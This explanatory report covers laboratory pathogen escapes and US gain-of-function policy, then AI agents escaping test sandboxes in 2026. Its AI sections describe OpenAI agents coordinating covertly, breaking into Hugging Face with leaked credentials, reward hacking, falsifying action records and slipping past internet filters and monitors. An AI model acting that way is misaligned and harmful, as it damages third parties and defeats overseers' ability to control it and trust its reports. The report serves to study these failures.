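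Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), caused by a coronavirus, killed nearly 800 people before the epidemic ended in July 2003. The virus then escaped from laboratories and caused new infections. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* counts six escapes, four of them from one laboratory in Beijing. Another was from a laboratory in Taipei that operated at biosafety level 4 (BSL-4), the strictest of the four levels.

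| Place and date | Probable cause | Who caught SARS | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, autumn 2003 | A student's samples of another virus also contained SARS | The student | Isolation of the patient, quarantine of contacts |
| Taipei, December 2003 | A researcher cleaned up a spill without proper protection | The researcher | Isolation of the patient, quarantine of contacts |
| Beijing, early 2004 | Staff handled virus that they wrongly believed they had killed | Four laboratory workers and seven other people, one of whom died | Closure of the institute, quarantine of hundreds of contacts |

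The Beijing outbreak spread because almost four weeks passed before doctors recognised it. A student from the institute travelled by train while ill, and her mother, who cared for her, died. A nurse who had treated the student infected several others. Blood tests later showed that two more employees had caught SARS in February without anyone noticing.

In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of cattle, sheep and pigs, broke out on a farm in southern England near the Pirbright laboratories, a site shared by a government research institute and a vaccine company. Both kept the strain responsible, which dated from 1967 and no longer circulated among animals. Investigators concluded that live virus had probably leaked from an old drain into soil soaked by heavy rain, and that construction lorries had carried the mud past the farm. The organisations on the site had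 known for years that the pipes were in poor condition but had not settled who would pay to replace them. Officials banned livestock movements and slaughtered the animals on affected farms. In September they declared the outbreak over, then found the disease on more farms, bringing the total to eight.

Officials could stop these outbreaks partly because SARS patients are most infectious when they are plainly ill, smallpox has a vaccine, and governments can slaughter cattle. Influenza is harder to stop because people spread it before they feel unwell. *Genomic population structure associated with repeated escape of Salmonella enterica ATCC14028s* lists the 1977 influenza pandemic among past escapes. The virus closely matched strains from about 1950, which suggests that it had been kept frozen since then. Some researchers think it came from a vaccine trial rather than a laboratory accident,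 but few believe it survived unchanged in nature.

### How often pathogens escape

Stuart Blacksell and colleagues (2024) made one of the most thorough recent counts of laboratory infections and escapes by searching journals and news reports from 2000 to 2021. They found 309 people who had caught an infection in a laboratory, eight of whom died, and 16 escapes. Half of the infections were with one type of salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning, and very few of the incidents threatened the public.

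Official American figures cover a narrower group of pathogens. From 2004 to 2010, laboratories sent the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) 639 reports of releases. Eleven involved an infected worker, and none of the infections was fatal or spread to anyone else. About 10,600 people had approved access to the listed pathogens in 2010. If the number was similar in the other years, there was about one reported infection a year for every 6,800 people with access. The rate among those who handled the pathogens daily must be higher, since some people with approval rarely handled them.

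Even a low rate adds up across many laboratories. If each has a chance p of an escape in a year, the chance of at least one escape over n laboratory-years is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each laboratory's annual chance of an escape, p, were 1 in 1,000 (an invented figure), a single laboratory would probably go centuries without one. But 100 such laboratories working for ten years make 1,000 laboratory-years, and the chance of at least one escape is about 63 per cent. The formula assumes that laboratories fail independently, so it would be unreliable if many of them shared the same faulty equipment.

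It is hard to estimate p. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* concludes that no existing list is complete, partly because the case reports depend on self-reporting. Technicians may mistake an infection for ordinary flu or keep quiet to protect their jobs, and laboratories may keep quiet to protect their funding. *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* adds that the cause often remains unknown even when an infection is reported. Many countries also publish no count of their laboratories or staff, so researchers cannot calculate an accident rate. Countries with the best reporting therefore report the most accidents, and a country that reports none may not be looking for them.

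Outsiders could not tell whether a recent death in Siberia resulted from a laboratory escape. A 28-year-old worker at a plague research institute in Irkutsk died of pneumonia on 2 October 2026, and the authorities quarantined about 200 people, according to The Korea Times' *What do we know about plague institute lab worker's death in Russia?* (2026). Open Magazine's *WHO Says Russia Reports No Plague Cases in Irkutsk* (2026) reports that Russia told WHO it had no cases of plague, but WHO kept asking what had caused the pneumonia. On 8 October the regional governor announced that preventive measures were complete and said the worker had community-acquired pneumonia, according to Meduza's *Siberian governor announces ‘all-clear’ following death of Russian plague research institute employee* (2026). That term means only that the patient fell ill outside hospital, and does not identify the germ.

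Jennifer Nuzzo, an epidemiologist at Brown University, had trouble reconciling the size of the quarantine with the official account. "Something is not adding up about this situation," she told Callaway in *Death in Siberia lab sparks plague fears*. Callaway's *Inside the plague research labs at the heart of a Russian mystery* reports that nearly two weeks after the death, officials had ruled out pneumonic plague but had not named the cause. Young people do sometimes die of ordinary pneumonia, and no public evidence links the woman's death to her work. But Russia had not published the genetic sequence of whatever infected her, which would have let scientists elsewhere check what it was.

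### What biosafety levels require

A laboratory has to take precautions before its first experiment, long before there is any product to certify. It chooses one of four biosafety levels based on how dangerous the organism is and what staff will do with it.

| Level | Typical organisms | Main precautions added |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Microbes not known to make healthy adults ill | Ordinary laboratory hygiene |
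| BSL-2 | Moderate hazards, such as salmonella | Restricted access, enclosed cabinets for work that creates spray |
| BSL-3 | Serious diseases that can spread through the air, such as tuberculosis | Two sets of doors, air that flows inwards |
| BSL-4 | Often fatal diseases with little or no treatment, such as Ebola | Sealed cabinets or suits with their own air supply, treatment of all air and waste |

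In the United States, an advisory government manual defines the biosafety levels. They become binding on a laboratory through its certificate to handle listed pathogens or the conditions of its NIH grants, so a private laboratory with neither may face few specific duties.

Another practical weakness of the levels is that they mostly protect the room where the work is done. At Pirbright the virus escaped through a drain outside, and in Beijing staff had moved supposedly dead virus to a less protected room. The US Army made the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. For about a decade, its Dugway site in Utah sent live anthrax, believed to be dead, to nearly 200 laboratories. The Army discovered this in 2015 because a private company tested a sample. Procedural errors by staff accounted for 69.3 per cent of incidents in the 2000 to 2021 count, according to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment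 Laboratories*. Stronger walls would have prevented few of those incidents, but having a second person check that samples were dead might have prevented more.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Most laboratories study pathogens that already exist, but some have created more dangerous ones. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as humans do. H5N1 had killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. People often call such work gain-of-function research, a loose term that also covers many harmless experiments.

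Supporters of these experiments argue that nature may produce the same virus anyway. If scientists know which mutations help bird flu spread among mammals, they can look for them in samples from farms and start work on vaccines early. Anthony Fauci, who then led the main American funder of infectious disease research, argued in 2012 that "the benefits of such experiments and the resulting knowledge outweigh the risks". Surveillance laboratories do check new bird flu samples for known mutations, some of which were found in experiments like these.

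The virologist Wain-Hobson, in *The Fauci factor*, answers that nobody had weighed the benefits against the risks before the experiments began. He adds that the work could not predict the next pandemic, and that a coronavirus, not H5N1, caused it. His point about prediction is fair against anyone who promised one, but weaker against the narrower claim that knowing the mutations helps scientists assess a virus that has already appeared.

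Estimates of the danger vary widely. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used American accident records to estimate that each BSL-3 laboratory has a 0.2 per cent chance per year of a worker becoming infected. They gave such an infection a 5 to 60 per cent chance of starting a pandemic if the virus spread easily, which makes the yearly chance of a pandemic roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per laboratory. Multiplying this by the number of people a pandemic might kill, they estimated an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory works with such a virus.

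Fouchier replied that his laboratory was much safer than the average one. He began with a lower rate of infection and reduced it again for each further safeguard, such as vaccinating staff. He calculated that an infection would spread beyond the laboratory less than once in 33 billion years. He was right that an average BSL-3 laboratory is a poor model for his own. But his figure allows almost no chance of an error in the calculation itself, the objection Ord and colleagues raised to very small estimates. A vaccine that does not match the altered virus, or a mislabelled vial, could affect the risk more than everything he counted. Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper figure has a weakness too, because it assumes that the altered virus would be about as deadly as H5N1 had been in recorded human cases.

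The COVID-19 pandemic made the specialist debate about laboratory escapes political, because the first known cases appeared in Wuhan, a Chinese city with a major coronavirus laboratory. In January 2025 the CIA leaned towards a laboratory origin, with low confidence. In June a WHO advisory group judged that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal source, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information the group requested.

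### American policy since May 2025

The US government paused funding for some of these experiments in 2014 and replaced the pause with case-by-case review in 2017. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. That June, NIH sent its researchers instructions on ending or suspending such work, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The order allowed 120 days for the new policy, which took more than fourteen months.

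On 20 July 2026, the United States Government (2026) issued a policy banning federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The government had reviewed such work before, but NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the new policy the first explicit prohibition.

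Experiments that might produce such an outcome can still be funded after review. The researcher must declare in writing whether a proposed experiment might do so. If it might, a committee at the researcher's institution helps assess the risks, and a single national body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. The national body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations of no concern. A scientist who gets an unexpectedly dangerous result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for the life sciences for up to five years.

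The earlier rules relied partly on lists of pathogens. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* points out that the new ones can apply to any biological agent. They can therefore cover pathogens that do not exist yet, but it is harder to tell which research falls under them. The government counts an outcome as possible if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". It gives no number, so some scientists may abandon useful work out of caution, while ambitious ones may decide that a likelihood is trivial.

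Even some supporters of stricter control worry that the vague wording will cause confusion, according to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a notice from the Society of Environmental Journalists. Experts cited in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) fear that the limits will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, approves of reviewing unclear cases individually, arguing that no list could anticipate everything biologists might do.

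Much of the system was still being set up in late 2026. The national review body was due by 18 October, detailed guidance by 17 November, and the institutions' own committees by mid-January 2027. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued their guidance and the review arrangements exist.

The ban also covers only federally funded work. An institution that takes federal money for some projects must report dangerous research that others fund, but a company that takes none is only strongly encouraged to follow similar rules. The government acknowledges that stopping all such research would require a new law. In November 2026, the law firm Jones Day still described action on private research as something for officials to explore (Jones Day, 2026).

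### Mirror life

The American list of banned work includes making mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet done. Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses left-handed amino acids to build proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Chemists can already make some mirror molecules, which are promising as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

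In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should build a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Several of them had wanted to make mirror cells. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might largely fail to notice a mirror bacterium, which could then multiply in people, animals and plants. Outside the body, the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could probably feed on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. Once established in soil or the sea, it might be impossible to remove.

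The scientists who warned about mirror life did not think better laboratories would solve the problem. A biologist could design a mirror organism to die without a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but the safeguard might fail, and someone else could leave it out. The benefits also seemed small beside the danger, because chemists can make mirror medicines without a living mirror cell. The scientists expected that building such a cell would take at least a decade. They therefore asked funders to refuse support now, unless strong evidence emerged that mirror life would be safe.

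Nobody can test this argument directly without making the organism. A real mirror bacterium might starve, or immune systems might cope with it better than expected. Teller's colleagues faced a similar problem in 1942, but the 38 scientists published their reasoning and a long technical report, so biologists anywhere could look for mistakes.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about where research should stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, would make mirror medicines much easier to produce, but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. The 2024 article did not recommend a ban on all mirror chemistry, and some chemists fear that a broad rule would end useful work to prevent a remote danger.

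A footnote in the American policy of July 2026 counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research. Wain-Hobson calls this "excellent". The footnote mentions organisms, so it does not cover molecules merely because they are mirrored. Designing a mirror organism on a computer generally remains eligible for federal money. Privately funded laboratories and laboratories in countries without such a rule can still try to build one, but for now they are held back mainly because nobody knows how.

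## AI models that reached outside systems during training and testing

Companies test frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day, for dangerous abilities before releasing them. To test whether a model can break into computer systems, a company gives it a practice target inside a sandbox. As in a high-containment laboratory, staff allow activity inside the sandbox that they would never allow outside, and rely on the sandbox to contain it. In 2026, AI agents in several such environments reached other organisations' computers.

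In the best-documented escape, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting firm Hugging Face in July. Transformer, a publication about AI, described it as apparently the first known case of a misaligned AI escaping containment and attacking a third party on its own. A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend.

### What OpenAI was testing in July

ExploitGym is a test of hacking skill. Each agent, a separate running copy of a model, gets a program with a known weakness. It must break into the program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof.

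According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers also use, and on a research model of similar size. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it. OpenAI ran both models without the safeguards that block dangerous hacking requests in its public products, because those safeguards would have hidden what the models could do. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access, but all the agents could install software from one internal store, which became the weak point.

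Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and ExploitGym's designers had warned that some of the weaknesses might be impossible to exploit. An agent with such a task could give up or look for another way to score, and training had sometimes rewarded the latter. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a high reward. OpenAI later found that such cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, had become more common during the research model's training.

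### Missed warnings

On 8 May, during training, an agent whose task depended on online files tried to break into the software store to reach the internet. The attempt failed but left a file in the store. Four days later, another agent left a note there to request a file it needed. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to leave their own, although OpenAI had given them no way to communicate. OpenAI thinks this behaviour came from other training, in which agents benefited from cooperating through an approved tool.

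| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged notes through the store and reached the internet | An internal team saw examples of both |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the store during an ExploitGym run | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Staff took it offline, cancelled the agents' access and rebuilt it |
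| 8 July | Reached the internet again, a day after testing resumed | No reported response until an alert on 19 July |

The staff who answered the June alert traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the store both to exchange messages and to move through the network. But the leaders who handled the failure of 5 July did not know about the messages or did not see why they mattered. They repaired the weakness the agents had used, and the agents soon found another.

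OpenAI's two accounts, both published on 26 August, differ on how far the company was to blame. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have". According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report showed that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

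### The break-in

On 10 July an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face login credentials already exposed on the public internet and shared them with the other agents. Between 11 and 13 July the agents used these credentials, together with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, to break in. They ran their own commands on 41 of its server processes, took full control of at least one machine, and collected passwords and keys for its cloud accounts and internal messaging. They also downloaded four private collections of code and some internal data, part of which they copied to public pages. They went from a single process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

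One agent altered a private copy of Hugging Face's source code and proposed the change, but the change never reached the firm's working software. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name at first. The technical report describes one of these intrusions, into an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public.

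Hugging Face noticed the attack first. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an AI agent and reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data.

On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to its own agents, which had by then gained administrator access to one of its research networks. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in to its systems, and OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July. OpenAI learned of the attack nine days after it began, through an alert about activity on its own network. Hugging Face might have linked the attack to OpenAI itself, since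 its investigation had also found traces of OpenAI's systems.

Stopping the models took longer still. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family by 23 July, then found and shut down another version on 29 July. It moved the weights to restricted storage. Shutting down the original agents sooner might not have ended the danger, because on 19 July agents running on a different unreleased model found keys the original agents had left behind and used them to regain control of the software store.

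### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI let three researchers from AI safety organisations, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, work at its offices for six days in July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on 7 to 13 July. The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had posted, and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and the reasoning they wrote as they worked.

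OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests. About 1,200 joined the message board, and roughly 700 of those later attacked Hugging Face. Of the tasks they discussed, 93 per cent came from the 198 that no model had solved. The agents divided up the work, and one assigned jobs to hundreds of others. Some risked ruining their own scores to gather information for the group.

The agents could have cheated without the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automatic scorer would check how they got each flag. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how the agents got the flags,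 so they could have submitted them on the first day.

Many agents recognised that they were breaking the rules. One wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. The refusals did little to hold back the group, because hundreds of agents kept working after others left the board.

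METR and OpenAI also differ over whether the agents managed to falsify the records of their actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records it examined, where an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its scorers and monitors rely on. The disagreement matters because a company can catch misbehaviour by reading such records only if they are accurate.

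METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, although METR says nothing important was removed beyond what the text discloses. There was far too much material to read, so the researchers relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and the counts are therefore estimates. The researchers also admit that wanting companies to stay willing to invite outsiders influenced some of the wording. METR's account is still better evidence than one by OpenAI alone.

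### Incidents at other organisations

When the UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, but told them to attack only a simulated network. OpenAI reports that the model took two actions outside that network while looking for a way into it. The institute had not told the agents what they could and could not do on the open internet, and considers this a possible cause.

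Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* mentions similar disclosures by other companies, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. One model made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

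On 18 June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal and opened private as well as public files. It was not taking a hacking test, but looking for figures on public spending on medicines. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI discovered the intrusion 54 days later, on 11 August, while reviewing what its models had done, and told the Australian government 30 days after that, on 10 September. Australian officials said the agent had not seen any individual's personal data.

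By late October, OpenAI's review had led it to notify more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR counted 44 incidents among the major developers, including some in which agents only faked their results. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These totals can't be converted into rates without knowing how many agents ran without incident.

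### The first pause

After the July attack, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running code in its research systems or using tools that could reach the internet, then let individual projects resume as it judged them safe. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that OpenAI had also suspended reward-based training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The company was also cautious because early evidence suggested that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its later *Path to Astra* (2026).

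OpenAI used the time to strengthen its sandboxes and extend its monitoring, which uses programs to check an agent's reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. The monitoring had covered much of the company's training and internal use, but not the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI began requiring it whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in training or testing. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the cost of running the monitored models.

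For the most serious alerts, the company also expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### The training run of 20 September

A month later an agent got past the new defences. It was practising web searches and had to identify the writer of a blog post from a set of clues. It was allowed to search a stored copy of the web but not the live web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's incident report at length on what followed.

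When its searches failed, the agent guessed that the question came from a well-known set of test questions. It found that set in the stored pages and looked there for the answer, without success. It then tested its network connection and found a gap in the filters that let it send questions to a public chatbot. It checked the connection with a question about France and received the reply "The capital of France is Paris". It then sent 18 more messages, of which 14 contained clues from the task and four asked for ways to reach more of the internet.

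Nobody has reported any damage, but OpenAI was slow to react. Its monitoring raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, according to Mediafax, and a staff member began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, which left staff unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, nearly three hours after the agent first got out. If the 30-minute limit applied to this alert, staff took about five times as long as it allowed.

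In its safety argument for the run, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring proved unreliable. Investigators found that other agents had got out by similar routes and that the monitors had underrated the seriousness of some of these escapes. Sometimes the monitors had classified an escape as a failed attempt because the agent did not get the information it was looking for.

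### The second pause and the restart

OpenAI halted the training and testing of its most capable models, along with any other work in which they used tools. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the improvements OpenAI made after July were not enough. The company abandoned further training of the model involved, even though the scoring in that exercise had correctly penalised the behaviour.

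During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own research systems. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. After July, the company had kept connections to a few services, such as logging and identity checks, and the agents found weaknesses in "almost every one of these services". The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes an experiment in which agents in separate environments exchanged information without a network connection or shared files. METR and Redwood found several more weaknesses, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

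OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. On 23 October it announced that, until it had better safeguards, frontier models would train on stored copies of web pages, without live internet access. The agent in September had worked under the same restriction, so the rule offered little new protection for that kind of exercise. The more useful change was to add several independent barriers, so that a single mistake would no longer let an agent out.

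A company that stops training can lose ground to rivals that continue. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports a later post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the September pause had hurt the company's competitive position. They proposed that developers agree on levels of ability that none would exceed without showing that its safeguards were adequate. That could reduce the disadvantage of being cautious, but companies with an interest in moving ahead would have to agree to it.

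### Faulty set-ups or weakening walls?

There is a good case that badly arranged tests caused these incidents. In July OpenAI gave persistent agents impossible tasks and let them share a service, with no monitor reading their reasoning. OpenAI called this an "outlier scenario" in its report. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public products, attempts to compromise other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. The company also found that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The British test had unclear instructions, and the September agent got out through a configuration error.

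The known harm was also small given how much access the agents had. OpenAI says the July incident did not affect its customers' data, although Fortune reported in September that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. This is only partly reassuring, because the agents held keys that would have let them do much more, and the damage was limited by what they happened to be looking for rather than by any barrier.

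The other view is that isolation weakens as the system inside it becomes more capable. The strongest evidence is that agents repeatedly found previously unknown flaws, since no company can configure a system correctly against a flaw it has not discovered. Agents also regained internet access within days of the July repairs, and escaped in September despite more thorough repairs in August. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board.

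Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The agents that searched OpenAI's systems for flaws during the pause were told to escape, so their success shows that they could get out, but not whether they would try unprompted. They also found no route that an agent could easily use while hiding from the monitors. Greater ability is one possible explanation for the July incident, but training may be another. The two models were similar in size, and the one OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork did most of the damage. A clearer test would give weaker and stronger models the same tasks in the same sandbox.

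The evidence supports a combination of the two explanations. Any large computer network contains mistakes, and most do no harm until somebody finds them. The foot-and-mouth virus at Pirbright escaped passively through a leaking drain, but a capable agent whose task is blocked may look for a gap, and a more capable one will probably find gaps that earlier models missed. Careful configuration therefore reduces the risk without removing it, and a company has to assume that some agents will get out.

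After an alert, the amount of harm depends on how quickly people act. In June staff saw the alert and let the test continue, and in September they took two and a half hours to stop the run. Better monitoring alone would not have solved either problem, because the monitors had already issued alerts.

### Safeguards at each stage

OpenAI has moved some way towards the more pessimistic view. In August it called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for the world. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document why a frontier training run is safe before continuing it. It borrowed the safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but conceded that AI developers cannot yet match those industries' rigour.

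On 16 November OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside organisations that would examine its work from inside the company. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess the behaviour and monitoring of the company's largest reward-based training run. The four organisations should see more than the three researchers could in six days, but they also depend on OpenAI for access.

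Two days later OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. During research the company relies mainly on containment, keeping models in restricted sandboxes inside further barriers, with no connection to the live internet. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work should stop automatically, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports.

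The company has also built a central system called Control Room, which can stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an order. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, it operates on the computers that run the models, so individual research projects no longer need their own way of shutting down. Control Room speeds up the shutdown itself, but in September most of the delay came before anyone gave the order. The automatic stop is meant to remove that delay, but an automatic stop failed in September.

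Containment matters less at the second stage, because employees can do little with a model that cannot reach other systems. They can connect it to the wider internet and to the company's messages, code and internal systems. OpenAI says that at this stage it relies more on the model's training, protections in the surrounding software and live monitoring to prevent the model from leaking data or bypassing its restrictions.

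## AI models used inside companies before release

In January 2025, many AI companies' safety policies focused on checking a model shortly before its public release. METR, writing about internal use that month, argued that this was too late.

### Why a test before release may come too late

METR accepts that testing AI models just before release, as carmakers crash-test cars, would make sense if most of the danger came from malicious customers or very wide use. But it is concerned about theft, misuse by staff and models with unintended goals.

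Testing a model just before release does little about security risks that arise earlier. A thief could copy the weights the day training ends, and an employee with access to the model could misuse it for months before the test. An agent with unintended goals could sabotage the company's research, copy its own weights to outside computers or try to win human supporters. METR thinks such risks could arise even during training.

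METR wants early security rules, like those for pathogens and nuclear technology, for AI that could automate AI research or help someone build advanced biological weapons. Companies cannot test a model before training it, so METR asks them to forecast its abilities and avoid building a model too dangerous for their safeguards. At a minimum, METR wants them to test for dangerous abilities before staff use the model widely.

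METR still considers the later tests probably necessary and acknowledges that they prevent many harms, such as criminals using a public AI service to break into computers.

METR also objects to companies building models in secret and announcing them on release, because the public then bears a risk it doesn't know about. For example, people are easier to fool with a fake photograph if they don't know that a program can make a photorealistic picture of any scene. METR admits that secrecy gives a model some protection, so it asks companies to publish their safety policies and disclose dangerous abilities without revealing everything about the model.

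Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) judge in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that an unreleased model is probably no easier to steal than a released one, and may be harder. Theft is a good reason to guard the weights from the moment they exist, but it does not make the months before release more dangerous than the months after. Misuse by staff is more specific to internal use, because staff may have access to versions of a model that lack the safeguards customers get.

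### The case that harm comes with deployment

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think benefits and risks arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". By "normal" they mean that a new method changes little until someone turns it into a product, people choose to use it, and institutions adapt to it. They do not mean that AI is minor, since they compare it to electricity.

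Each of these steps takes time. Electric generators were in use for nearly 40 years before they had a clear effect on productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Safety concerns slow adoption further. The company Epic sold hospitals a program to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The program relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same caution wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

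They also doubt that anyone developing a model can make it safe against misuse. A model can be asked to write a persuasive email for marketing or for fraud, and only the sender knows which. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff offer better protection, and they work whether or not an AI wrote the message. The place to stop biological weapons is the point where someone tries to obtain the materials.

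Narayanan and Kapoor respond to concerns about misalignment by arguing that organisations don't hand important decisions to untested systems. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible runs red lights or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They accept that some models have already behaved deceptively, but treat deception as an engineering problem that AI can help detect.

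They also reject the comparison with nuclear weapons, except for military AI, which they leave aside. For accidents, they prefer to compare AI with nuclear power. An unsafe reactor mostly harms the country that built it, so governments had no reason to race one another to build unsafe reactors. Public backlash also held the industry back in many countries.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, strict limits on development would do little good and some harm. Fewer companies would control powerful models, and people defending computer networks would lose access to useful tools. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on making society resilient, though they support requirements for developers to be open about their work.

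They published a guide to the essay that September in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, adding that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so a system cannot overcome them by improving its own design. They also said that people could keep AI under control without first ensuring that it shared their goals. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems.

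### Where the two sides part

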